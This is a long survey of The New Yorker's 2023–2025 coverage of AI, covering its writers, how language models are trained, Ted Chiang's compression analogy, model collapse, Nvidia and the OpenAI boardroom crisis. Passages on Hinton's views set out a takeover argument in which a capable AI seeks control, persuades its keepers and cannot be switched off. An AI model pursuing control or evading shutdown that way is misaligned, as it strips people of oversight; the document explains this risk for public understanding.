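# The New Yorker's coverage of AI labs and AI risk, 2023 to 2025

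## The magazine, its writers and the ideas they covered

The New Yorker is an American magazine of journalism, criticism, fiction and cartoons. Harold Ross and Jane Grant founded it in 1925, David Remnick has edited it since 1998, and Condé Nast publishes it. It comes out 47 times a year and had a circulation of about 1.3 million in October 2025. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on request. Over the next three years the magazine ran many pieces on artificial intelligence, about what chatbots are, who builds them, and whether their successors could become dangerous.

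The New Yorker's coverage of AI matters largely because it reaches people who would never open a trade publication or a research paper. Few people read the magazine for its technology coverage, and its articles on AI appear among theatre reviews and short stories. In 2012 the Pew Research Center ranked it near the top of the major American outlets for its share of college-educated readers. The articles are also long enough to explain things. Joshua Rothman, who wrote several of the pieces on AI, spoke on the radio of having to produce "a 10,000-word article" to pass on what he had learned. The magazine is known for checking facts closely, and it has covered a frightening technology at length before, giving a whole issue to John Hersey's "Hiroshima" shortly after the Second World War.

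### Four kinds of piece

An essay argues for a view through reasoning and comparison, and a reader can test the argument without knowing anyone in the industry. A feature relies on interviews and access, so it depends heavily on who agreed to talk and what they wanted known. A profile is a feature about one person. An explainer describes how a system works, and a specialist can check it for mistakes. Some columns weigh other people's forecasts, which later events can support or contradict. Some pieces mix these forms, and the labels below give only the main type of each.

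| Online date | Piece | Author | Kind | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 9, 2023 | "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web" | Ted Chiang | Essay | A chatbot as an inexact copy of the text behind it |
| Apr 13, 2023 | "What Kind of Mind Does ChatGPT Have?" | Cal Newport | Explainer | How a chatbot produces its answers |
| Apr 20, 2023 | "There Is No A.I." | Jaron Lanier | Essay | Why people should stop mythologizing the technology |
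| May 4, 2023 | "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?" | Ted Chiang | Essay | Whose interests AI serves at work |
| Nov 13, 2023 | "Metamorphosis" | Joshua Rothman | Feature | Profile of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton |
| Nov 13, 2023 | "Begin End" | James Somers | Essay | A programmer on the future of his craft |
| Nov 13, 2023 | "In Front of Their Faces" | Eyal Press | Feature | Police use of facial recognition |
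| Late Nov 2023 | "How Jensen Huang's Nvidia Is Powering the A.I. Revolution" | Stephen Witt | Feature | The main maker of AI chips |
| Dec 1, 2023 | "The Inside Story of Microsoft's Partnership with OpenAI" | Charles Duhigg | Feature | The two companies and their alliance |
| Mar 11, 2024 | "Among the A.I. Doomsayers" | Andrew Marantz | Feature | The Berkeley circles that argue over AI catastrophe |
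| Aug 31, 2024 | "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art" | Ted Chiang | Essay | Art and generated work |
| Oct 3, 2024 | "What Kind of Writer Is ChatGPT?" | Cal Newport | Explainer | What it is like to write with a chatbot |
| Spring 2025 | "Are We Taking A.I. Seriously Enough?" | Joshua Rothman | Column | Why people outside the industry should weigh in |
| May 2025 | "Two Paths for A.I." | Joshua Rothman | Column | Two conflicting forecasts |
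| Aug 12, 2025 | "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" | Cal Newport | Column | Whether progress has slowed |
| Nov 2025 | "The Case That A.I. Is Thinking" | James Somers | Explainer | Whether these systems think |

The magazine often posts a piece online under a different title, days before the date on the printed issue. Marantz's feature was titled "O.K., Doomer" in print, and *New Yorker article on AI debate* (laskenlog, 2024) cites it from the March 18 issue. It was on the website a week earlier, when *Among the A.I. Doomsayers* (Covarrubias, 2024) linked to it on a forum for people who follow AI risk. According to NextDraft's *An Open(AI) Marriage*, Duhigg was finishing his article on Microsoft and OpenAI when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back.

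### The issue of November 2023

Three of the pieces in the table appeared in the November 20 issue. It also included a report on Holly Herndon, an artist preparing for "a world shaped by A.I.", and a review essay on how much it matters that people can now generate fake videos indistinguishable from real ones (The New Yorker, 2023). On the magazine's radio programme, Remnick called it "an entire issue on artificial intelligence", though it also included a review of a book on Charlie Chaplin and a column about an oboist.

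That broadcast, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, centred on Rothman's profile and played parts of his interview with Hinton. Rothman had prepared by taking an online course in linear algebra, the mathematics behind these systems. He and Remnick also discussed other articles in the issue. Rothman said that a competent coder with imagination might now do the work of five. Discussing Press's article about the police, he said that people find it hard to overrule a computer that looks objective. He expected the same problem in medicine, where a doctor who doubts a machine's diagnosis would have to go on the record against it. The worries in the issue ranged from present-day wrongful identification to the loss of human control at some unknown date, and Rothman told listeners that there was "huge disagreement" about where the technology would lead.

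### The writers

Ted Chiang writes science fiction and has won four Hugo and four Nebula awards. The film *Arrival* is based on one of his stories. He has a degree in computer science and worked for years as a technical writer in the software industry. Jaron Lanier helped found the field of virtual reality and has worked at Microsoft since 2006. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and so has a large stake in the business he writes about. Microsoft Research lists his New Yorker essay *There Is No A.I.* among its publications.

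Cal Newport is a professor of computer science at Georgetown University. He studies the theory of distributed systems, in which many computers work on one task, and does not build language models. He has also written popular books on concentration and digital distraction. James Somers is a programmer and journalist, and in 2023 he wrote partly about his own livelihood.

The others are reporters and editors by trade, so they sell writing, which the machines they covered also produce. Rothman was the magazine's ideas editor when he profiled Hinton and a staff writer by 2025. Marantz, on the staff since 2011, had earlier published *Antisocial*, a book about online extremists, and so came to the AI debate as an observer of subcultures. Duhigg reports on companies, and Press on the police and facial recognition. Witt has an ordinary commercial interest in the subject because his profile of Nvidia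 grew into a book, *The Thinking Machine*, according to *Raking in the Chips* in the Claremont Review of Books.

### The agreement between Condé Nast and OpenAI

The New Yorker's owner, Condé Nast, does business with OpenAI, one of the companies the magazine's writers cover. On August 20, 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a partnership with Condé Nast to display material from The New Yorker, Vogue, Wired and other titles in ChatGPT and in SearchGPT, then a prototype search service that gave answers with links to their sources. OpenAI also said it was collecting feedback from its news partners on SearchGPT's design and performance.

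The Washington Times (2024) reported that the licence runs for several years and that neither company disclosed the terms, so the price is unknown. It is also unclear whether OpenAI may train its models on the articles, because its announcement covers display and does not mention training. In a memo to staff printed in InPublishing's *Condé Nast announces OpenAI partnership*, Condé Nast's chief executive, Roger Lynch, presented the deal as a matter of principle. He promised to continue "the fight for fair deals" until all AI developers took publishers' rights seriously, "as OpenAI has".

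Ten of the sixteen pieces in the table came out before the agreement. The first piece after it, published eleven days later, was Chiang's essay on why AI would not make art.

### How a language model learns

Nearly all the systems in these articles are neural networks, programs inspired by the brain and made of many simple connected units. Hinton explained on the radio that a neuron receives signals from other neurons, gives more weight to some than to others, and sends out its own signal if the total is high enough. In an artificial network, the strengths of the connections are numbers called weights. A large network has billions of them, set by training rather than chosen one by one by a programmer.

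A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. It starts with random weights, so its first guesses are worthless. The training software feeds it a stretch of real writing, such as "She filled the kettle to make some", and the network assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might follow. If the real next word is "tea" and the network gave it a probability of 2%, the software converts that probability into a penalty. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability, which is about 3.9 for 2% and 0.7 for 50%. The software then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have lowered the penalty, and shifts all the weights a little in the better direction. It repeats this process over an enormous amount of text. To write an answer, the finished model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text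 so far and predicts again.

Hinton, Chiang and Lanier disagree about how much a machine must understand to predict well. Hinton says that "to do auto-complete properly, you have to understand how the world works". Chiang and Lanier think auto-complete involves far less understanding.

Neural networks require a huge amount of simple arithmetic. In WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*, broadcast in spring 2025, Witt explained that Nvidia's chips suit this work because they split a mathematical problem into many parts and solve them at the same time. The company had designed such chips for video games. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky of the University of Toronto used two of its consumer gaming cards in his bedroom to train a network that broke through the field's old limits. Witt guesses that AI would be about ten years behind without Nvidia.

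Engineers call this first long stage pretraining. It produces a model that can continue almost any text but is not yet very useful as an assistant. In post-training, developers refine the model for particular uses, for example with samples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies, or programming tasks that a computer can mark. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, a post on his website about his August 2025 column, Newport compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up.

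A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or made up. Pretraining helps explain why this happens, because it penalizes a model for predicting its training text badly, and a false sentence can look as probable as a true one. One reader who commented under Newport's post had given a puzzle from work to a version of GPT-5, the model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The model gave references to follow up, which the reader knew were fake because the reader was their supposed author.

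Scaling means improving a model by making it larger and training it on more data with more computing power. In an interview carried by NSPR (2025), Newport traced the industry's faith in scaling to a 2020 paper that projected how fast models would improve as they grew. OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 then matched the projected curve. Companies could therefore expect to get better models by spending more, which explains much of the investment in chips and data centres. In his 2025 column, Newport asked whether the curve still held.

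Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend and never seek control over people. Hinton argued that this might be hard because an effective system has to set itself smaller goals on the way to a larger one, as a traveller who wants to get home must first reach an airport. More control helps with almost any goal, so a capable system could come to seek it without being asked, and might conclude that it should stop people from interfering. Hinton said that nobody knew how to rule this out, and that cutting the system off from the physical world would not be enough, because a system much more intelligent than its keepers could persuade them to act for it. The argument assumes a system that pursues its goals with some persistence, and the magazine's writers disagree about whether chatbots do.

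In this debate, existential risk means the risk that AI will end humanity or permanently take away people's control of their future. Mistaken arrests and lost jobs are serious harms but not existential ones. Hinton also distinguished the fear of an AI takeover from the fear that a dictator will order a weapon to murder people.

How much time people have to prepare depends partly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and those systems do the same. Rothman described two futures to Remnick in 2025. In the first, AI learns to improve itself and outsiders get little chance to intervene. In the second, the technology "just takes a while", and there is time to pass laws, such as one against computers that pose as adults to prey on children.

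## Essays on what chatbots are and whom they serve

On February 9, 2023, ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, The New Yorker posted Ted Chiang's "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web". Chiang compared the chatbot to a JPEG, a common type of image file, to explain why ChatGPT made things up and why people should be slow to publish what it wrote. TIME later called the piece "viral" and Chiang one of the sharpest critics of AI "and the corporations behind it". This essay is the easiest of the magazine's AI essays to test, because compression has an exact meaning and researchers have since measured a good deal of it.

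### The photocopier and the JPEG

The analogy starts with a faulty photocopier. In July 2013 people in Germany scanned a construction plan on a Xerox machine and found that the copy labelled one room as about 22 square metres and the much larger room next to it as 14. In a table of costs, a 65 had become an 85, which someone noticed only because the costs should have risen down the column. David Kriesel, who made the fault public, explained it in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*. To save space, the machine cut each page into small patches, grouped those that looked alike, stored one from each group and printed it in place of the others, so a 6 grouped with the 8s came out as a crisp 8.

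Chiang's example is a photocopier that used lossy compression, which saves space by discarding some of the data, so software can restore only an approximation. JPEG files store photographs this way, while lossless formats such as zip files allow an exact reconstruction. Chiang did not object to lossy copying itself. In a passage that appears in Althouse's *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), he wrote that everyone would have known from blurry printouts that the copies were inaccurate, whereas this machine's numbers were "readable but incorrect". The bug was eight years old when Kriesel found it, and he estimated that hundreds of thousands of the machines were in use.

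Chiang then applied the idea to language models. Training compresses a vast amount of text into a much smaller set of weights, which keep the gist and lose most of the wording. The model answers with an approximation, but it never looks blurred because it is grammatical prose. A hallucination is like the false 8, because the model replaces lost detail with something plausible.

Chiang also suggested that ChatGPT fills its gaps by interpolation, much as image software often restores a lost pixel by averaging the pixels around it. According to the extracts in Punya Mishra's *ChatGPT as a blurry jpeg of the web*, Chiang thought ChatGPT was doing this when asked to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, producing text that would lie between a description of the lost sock and the Declaration.

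Finally, Chiang asked how GPT-3 could fail at elementary-school arithmetic when such models could write passable college essays. He reasoned that a lossless ChatGPT would answer every question with a word-for-word quotation, and people would think of it as a slightly better search engine, but that the real one rephrases, as a student who has grasped the material does, which gives an illusion of understanding.

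### Prediction as compression

The claim that language models compress text is close to literally true. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains the connection. If a sender and a receiver have the same language model, the sender can transmit a text using fewer bits for words to which the model assigns a higher probability. A word with a probability of 50% takes about one bit, and a word at 2% takes about 5.6. These numbers are the training penalty from the previous section in different units, so training a model to predict text is the same as training it to compress text.

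Delétang and colleagues tried this on kinds of data the models were hardly built for. Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, a lossless image format, reduced the patches to 58.5%, and the audio format FLAC reduced the speech to 30.3%. These figures exclude the size of the model itself. When the researchers included it, the total for a gigabyte of Wikipedia compressed by a model with seven billion weights was about fourteen times the original size.

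That scheme is lossless because the sender also transmits whatever the model failed to predict, whereas a chatbot has only its weights. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue that training is lossy compression, and themselves compare it to JPEG. They tracked an open model through training and estimated how much information its internal states held about the text it had just read and the text to come. At first the model gained information about the text to come. Then, as its predictions stopped improving much, it lost information about what it had read, except what helped it predict.

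Chiang had the right kind of process, but his inference from it is weaker. Across 47 open models, Conklin and colleagues found that those closer to the theoretical optimum for compression tended to do better on benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and reasoning (a correlation of 0.52). If compression were an alternative to competence, we would not expect models that compress better to be more competent. The correlation cannot settle what understanding is, but it fits at least as well with Geoffrey Hinton's view, that good prediction requires understanding, as it does with Chiang's.

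Computer scientists had seen the difficulty within days. The blog Computational Complexity replied with a different analogy in *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023). A JPEG is meant to recreate one particular picture, but a chatbot asked for an encyclopedia article doesn't need to recreate the existing one, since many other articles would explain the topic as well or better. Training removes the randomness in how the existing article was written, as a factory removes water from orange juice, and the chatbot adds new randomness when it writes, as water is added back to the concentrate.

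The post expressed this mathematically. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text *x*, written K(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A program *p* might instead describe a set of *m* acceptable articles that includes *x*. Picking out *x* then takes another log *m* bits, and for a good description, the length of *p* plus log *m* is about equal to K(*x*). On this account, the ideal chatbot holds *p* and picks an article from the set at random, so choosing a different article from the one on Wikipedia is not an error.

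A reader who commented on the post defended Chiang, arguing that the "original picture" could be the knowledge in the text, which the model does approximate. Both points hold, but for different questions. The photocopier comparison works well for questions with one right answer, such as the area of a room or the details of a citation, but poorly for those with many good answers, such as how photosynthesis works.

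The machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho accepted Chiang's analogy but drew a different lesson from it in *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?* A lossy copy can go wrong by losing things that were common in the original or by making things likely that were never there. An invented object is a defect in a photograph, but in a language model the same tendency both produces hallucinations and lets the model answer new questions well. Chiang explains the hallucinations in his essay but writes little about the good answers.

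### What a model remembers word for word

Chiang also wrote that anyone looking for an exact sequence from the original would find only an approximation. This is right for most text, because a model has too little room to store most of its training text exactly. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that a model can store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with eight billion weights could hold 3.6 gigabytes. Such a model may train on 15 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), which take up about seven terabytes, roughly two thousand times as much. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized particular passages until they ran out of room, then began to replace them with general patterns.

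There are striking exceptions. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They took a 100-token passage starting at roughly every tenth character of a book, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorized if the probability was at least 0.1%. That threshold is stricter than it may sound, because a model that gave each correct token a 90% probability would get all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time.

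Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. However, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it reproduced nearly the whole text. Unlike the blurry JPEG, which loses detail fairly evenly across the picture, a language model can retain one book nearly verbatim and only a faint trace of another, a difference that matters to copyright lawyers.

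### Copies of copies

In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, Ted Chiang warned that the web would become "a blurrier version of itself" as people published more model-written text, just as a JPEG gets worse each time it is resaved. He predicted that OpenAI would try hard to keep such text out of GPT-4's training data. He also suggested judging a model by whether its maker would train the next one on its output, a test that Jason Kottke's post *Ted Chiang* passes on.

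The following year, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) ran a version of the experiment in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate an artificial dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and so on. Given a passage about medieval church building, the first model kept writing about churches but muddled the dates. By the fifth generation, the continuation was about something "translated into more than 100" languages.

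When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare material is lost first. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions some fact, and a perfect model generates 10,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case the successor can't learn it. Common facts survive many more rounds. Shumailov and colleagues called this process model collapse. They found that the damage was only minor when they mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each round.

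Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, replied that the alarm about model collapse was greater than the evidence supported. They read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, some of which contradict each other. Many of the most pessimistic results rest on the unrealistic assumption that developers discard all earlier data after each round and train only on the latest model's output. Schaeffer and colleagues did accept that the loss of rare material is a real threat.

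Developers meanwhile began deliberately training models on synthetic text, which Chiang expected them to avoid. His specific prediction about GPT-4 is hard to check because OpenAI has not published what it trained the model on, but the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than eight trillion tokens of synthetic training text, about 6.5 trillion of which came from rephrasing web pages. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over a thousand models to test whether synthetic text helps. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same level of prediction five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text gave no such advantage, and training only on synthetic textbooks gave notably worse results.

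In the 2026 study *It's All Training*, researchers at the company Pleias and several universities trained models only on synthetic text that other models had written from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Their model with 600 million weights beat two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia itself and one on educational documents, by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests. The model trained on synthetic text did poorly on tests of broad web knowledge, as one would expect from such a narrow source.

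By Chiang's own test, then, model-written text has become good enough for its makers to train on. The photocopier comparison misleads here because developers can choose what to copy and check the result against a source, and they do both. His worry has held up better on the open web, where text gets no such selection or checking. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated from a sample of five million pages that 24% of the pages a web crawler can reach contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since.

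Nearly four-fifths of the increase since late 2021 came from the least-connected sites, such as those of small businesses, local groups and individuals. The study measures how common such text is, not how accurate it is, so it cannot show that the web has become blurrier. But a dog-walking service or a rabbit breeder may well be the only source for what its page says, and Shumailov's result is a reason to worry about that kind of information.

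### From arithmetic to the Riemann hypothesis

Chiang treated GPT-3's bad arithmetic as a sign that language models reproduce the surface of a subject without its principles. The clearest evidence against that view came from mathematics in 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

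Nobody had written such a proof before, so the web contained no original for Claude to blur. A plausible but wrong step, like the copier's 8, would have failed the check. The proof is a counterexample to the idea that a language model can only repackage what people have already published.

Chiang was describing a product of early 2023, though, and the systems of 2026 are different. Post-training now relies heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check. A model trained only to imitate the web might have stayed much closer to his description. Claude also had help from Levent Alpöge, who guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Models still hallucinate, and their false references look just like real ones.

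### Who gains from the machine

In May 2023 Chiang turned to the question of whom AI serves. "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?" likens AI to a management consultancy, which helps the owners of a business get more out of it at the expense of its workers. The essay develops an earlier remark of Chiang's, recalled by Kottke, that fears about AI are mostly fears about capitalism.

The research on compression doesn't affect this argument, which would apply just as well to a machine that understood everything, and perhaps better, since a more capable machine can replace more people. Joshua Rothman remarked that one imaginative coder might now do the work of five, which leaves open who gets the money saved on the other four salaries. Chiang's answer was that the owners will, unless something makes them share. The comparison to consultants is weakest where workers can buy the same tools cheaply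 and start their own businesses, since few workers could hire a team of consultants. Figures on wages and profits, unlike an analogy, could show which of these outcomes is occurring.

His third essay, "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art", followed in August 2024. Willison, a programmer who collects Chiang's remarks on his blog, reproduced the central passage. Chiang proposed that art is "something that results from making a lot of choices". A 10,000-word story takes about 10,000 choices, and a 100-word prompt contains about 100, so the program has to fill in the other 9,900.

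Chiang's argument from counting choices holds for a person who types one prompt and accepts the result, but not for someone who writes hundreds of prompts, discards most of the drafts and rewrites the rest line by line. That person has also made thousands of choices, so Chiang's own standard would seem to allow the result as art. His title, "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art," is therefore stronger than his argument. Counting choices also doesn't measure how much each one matters. A photographer may decide only where to stand and when to press the button, and a haiku has room for very few words. Chiang's point about effort is still fair, because a person who makes almost no decisions about a piece of writing has little claim to have written it.

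### Credit, payment and copyright

Jaron Lanier also thought people had the wrong picture of these systems, and blamed the name "artificial intelligence". According to the summary printed with his essay "There Is No A.I.", there are ways to control the technology, "but first we have to stop mythologizing it". Chiang agreed about the name, and in a June 2023 remark that Willison preserved, he endorsed a joke that it was "a poor choice of words in 1954".

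Lanier proposed seeing a language model as a collaboration among everyone whose writing went into it. He argued that when an answer relies on particular people's work, they should get credit, and in some cases money. The idea appeals partly because it explains a mysterious machine as the work of many people.

Research on memorization suggests how far a scheme for paying the people whose writing trains a model could work. If a model has memorized a novel almost word for word, the contributor is easy to name. For most text, though, the model retains patterns from millions of documents, and there may be no sensible way to divide an answer among their writers. A payment scheme could therefore reward famous authors, whose books turn up everywhere, and not the person who once explained a plumbing repair on a forum. Synthetic data makes credit harder to assign, because a model can learn that repair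 from another model's rephrasing without training on the original words.

Louis Menand took up the legal side in January 2024, in "Is A.I. the Death of I.P.?" Courts, unlike essayists, must decide whether a copy exists. Cooper and colleagues separate three issues in the dozens of American lawsuits: whether a company may train on protected books without permission, whether the trained model is itself a copy of them, and whether its output infringes. Writing in 2025, they counted two US decisions on training. Both held, with significant limitations, that training can be fair use, the legal exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

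Their own experiments concern the other two issues, and the results partly help both sides. A model that can recite a novel is hard to describe as a mere collection of statistics, as technology companies like to do. A court that judged such a model an infringing copy could in principle order its destruction. But authors who want to sue as a group must show that they suffered a similar wrong, and memorization varies enormously from book to book.

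### The use of an analogy

In *The Fallacy of Compression*, the legal scholar Matthew Sag criticizes the comparison of training to compression, which Chiang made famous. He calls it "technically accurate" in the computer scientist's sense of the word but thoroughly misleading for everyone else, because most people associate "compression" with music files and photographs. A reader who accepts the comparison may also believe that the model stores a copy of every book, which is false for most books and nearly true for a few.

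An analogy supports a conclusion only if the two things work alike in the relevant way. Chiang could use photocopiers to explain hallucination because they and language models both discard detail and fill the gap with something that looks right. But the two differ in what they can produce beyond the original, so he couldn't have used the comparison to predict whether a model would one day prove a theorem, which researchers had to find out by building better models.

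Domenic Denicola, a software developer, thought the JPEG comparison was wrong but saw that technical papers would not change people's minds. He wrote that analogies are themselves lossy compression, and that only a better analogy could replace this one. He borrowed the idea that a language model is a simulator that can play many characters, and that ChatGPT is the character its makers tuned it to play. Unlike the JPEG comparison, this explains why a model that fails a word problem as a bland assistant may solve it when told to act as an algebra teacher. The photocopier comparison is still more useful to someone about to rely on a reference that a chatbot has supplied.

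## Reporting on AI's builders and the people who fear it

Readers can judge Ted Chiang's photocopier comparison for themselves, but with the magazine's features they have to trust the reporter and the reporter's sources. Four features from late 2023 and early 2024 covered Geoffrey Hinton, the chipmaker Nvidia, the alliance between Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Berkeley circles where people argue about whether AI will kill everyone. The feature on Microsoft and OpenAI included a serious accusation against Sam Altman, based on one unnamed source. A lawsuit and a second New Yorker investigation have since produced a good deal of evidence about it.

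### Hinton's case for worry

Joshua Rothman's profile of Hinton centred on Hinton's change of mind about how urgent AI's risks were. Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades while few people expected much of them. Rothman said Hinton himself once thought machines like today's might be a hundred years away, so he saw no hurry to worry about them.

Hinton's first argument was that a machine has to understand a great deal to predict the next word well. In WNYC Studios' broadcast of the interview, Rothman objected that writing feels deliberate, unlike riding a bicycle. Hinton replied that when a writer is halfway through a sentence, a word comes to mind because it fits. The writer can't say where it came from, though choosing it draws on "more or less everything you ever learned". He compared this to a grandmaster seeing a good move at a glance, or an experienced doctor looking at a patient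 and knowing what is wrong. He argued that much of human expertise is learned intuition like this, and that neural networks are good at learning intuitions. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks prediction is too simple to involve understanding, but it leaves open whether a network that predicts as well as a person has learned the same things.

The way networks share knowledge frightened Hinton. Two copies of a network have identical connections, so a change in the weights that teaches one copy something will teach the other the same thing. Hinton imagined 10,000 copies, each training on different data and sharing its weight updates with the rest. If each copy trained on a thousand different books, every copy would learn from all ten million. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring. Developers do train large models roughly this way, by spreading the data over many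 chips. But a released chatbot's weights normally stay fixed, so what one copy picks up in a conversation doesn't reach the others.

Finally, Hinton argued that a capable system would seek control because control helps with almost any goal. He answered the objection that machines don't want anything with the example of a chess computer, which has no ego but still tries to win. His argument is weaker when it moves from control being useful to a system seeking it. Being trusted is also useful for almost any goal, and a system that people can switch off may achieve more by cooperating with them. This is less reassuring if people can no longer switch the system off, which is the situation Hinton fears.

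Rothman asked why people shouldn't just unplug AI. Hinton thought it reasonable to say that the world would be better off without AI, as it might have been without fossil fuels, but he expected competition between countries to keep anyone from stopping. He said that people know what a solution to climate change looks like but lack the will to carry it out, whereas on AI, "I have no advice". He could only urge clever young people to work on whether anyone can prevent AI from ever wanting to take over.

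### Huang's case against it

Stephen Witt's profile of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, described a man with the opposite view. Nvidia became known for its video game chips. To draw a game, a chip must compute the colour of millions of pixels many times a second, and it can compute many at once because one pixel rarely depends on another. A neural network multiplies vast numbers of inputs by weights, and most of those multiplications don't depend on each other either.

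Witt told WNYC Studios in 2025 that Nvidia had hoped scientists would find some remarkable use for its chips but did not know what it would be. After Alex Krizhevsky succeeded with two gaming cards in 2012, researchers built their software around Nvidia's products. A rival now has to match the speed of Nvidia's chips and may also have to persuade scientists to rewrite a million lines of code.

Witt asked Huang about the dangers of AI in every interview, and Huang always brushed him off. When Witt showed him a 1964 clip of the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke talking about machines that might outthink people, Huang started screaming at him and said, with an expletive, that he had never read Clarke's books. In Witt's words, Huang "thinks Hinton is crazy." Witt also says Huang considers arguing against AI as pointless as arguing against electricity or agriculture.

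Hinton had said much the same about the chances of stopping AI. The two men disagree about whether it is dangerous, and the comparison with electricity doesn't help there, because people worry that AI will form plans, which electricity can't do. Huang also earns his fortune from the chips. Hinton had made money from AI too, having sold a company to Google for $44 million, but he was warning people about the industry. Witt's access let him see how Huang reacts when asked whether AI is dangerous, which is worth knowing, but Witt did not get an answer.

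### Doomers and accelerationists

Some people in technology, known as accelerationists, have turned Huang's attitude into a cause. They want companies to build AI as fast as possible because they expect it to bring cures and wealth that people would otherwise get later or never. They call their opponents doomers. Andrew Marantz's March 2024 feature covered this quarrel, focusing on the circle around Katja Grace, a Berkeley researcher who surveys AI scientists about the future of their field. People in such circles ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to an AI catastrophe.

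The case for delaying AI depends partly on how much a delay would lower the chance of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously to the accelerationists, that AI would eventually prevent all those deaths, so that a year's delay would mean 60 million more of them. If researchers used that year to lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, they would save, on average, 80 million of the eight billion people now alive, and the delay would be worth it. If they lowered it by only a tenth of a point, the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented, unless future generations count too. Nobody knows how much a year's delay would lower the risk, and many accelerationists doubt that it would make AI any safer.

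Marantz's *Among the AI Doomsayers* ran in print under the teasing title "O.K., Doomer", but the title did not put off everyone who worries about AI. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce AI risk, links to the article on its website. A portrait of a social circle can help outsiders see why its members take an idea seriously, but how they live is not evidence about the risk itself.

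The quarrel also influenced how people understood the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. One popular explanation was that directors afraid of AI had fired Altman to slow AI down. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares many of the doomers' fears, rejected that explanation in *OpenAI #12* and blamed Altman's allies for much of its spread.

### One source on a boardroom plot

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora. Staff threatened to leave en masse, and Altman was back within five days.

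Charles Duhigg was already reporting on Microsoft and OpenAI before the crisis over Altman's ouster began. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* summarizes an account that a person familiar with the events gave in Duhigg's December 1 article. According to this person, Toner had co-written a paper that criticized the rush set off by ChatGPT and praised OpenAI's competitor Anthropic for holding back its own chatbot. Altman confronted her, then spoke to other directors one by one about replacing her. When the directors compared notes, the person said, they found that he had falsely presented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman's side was that he had been "ham-fisted" but not manipulative.

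Both sides therefore accepted that Altman wanted Toner out. They disagreed about whether he had deceived directors to get his way.

Toner's first public explanation, reported by Fortune (2023) a week after the article, was only that the board had meant to strengthen OpenAI. She was blunter in May 2024, saying that Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She added that the directors were already talking seriously about firing him when he did this. Sutskever later testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. So the dispute over the paper can't have started the board's distrust, though it may have deepened it.

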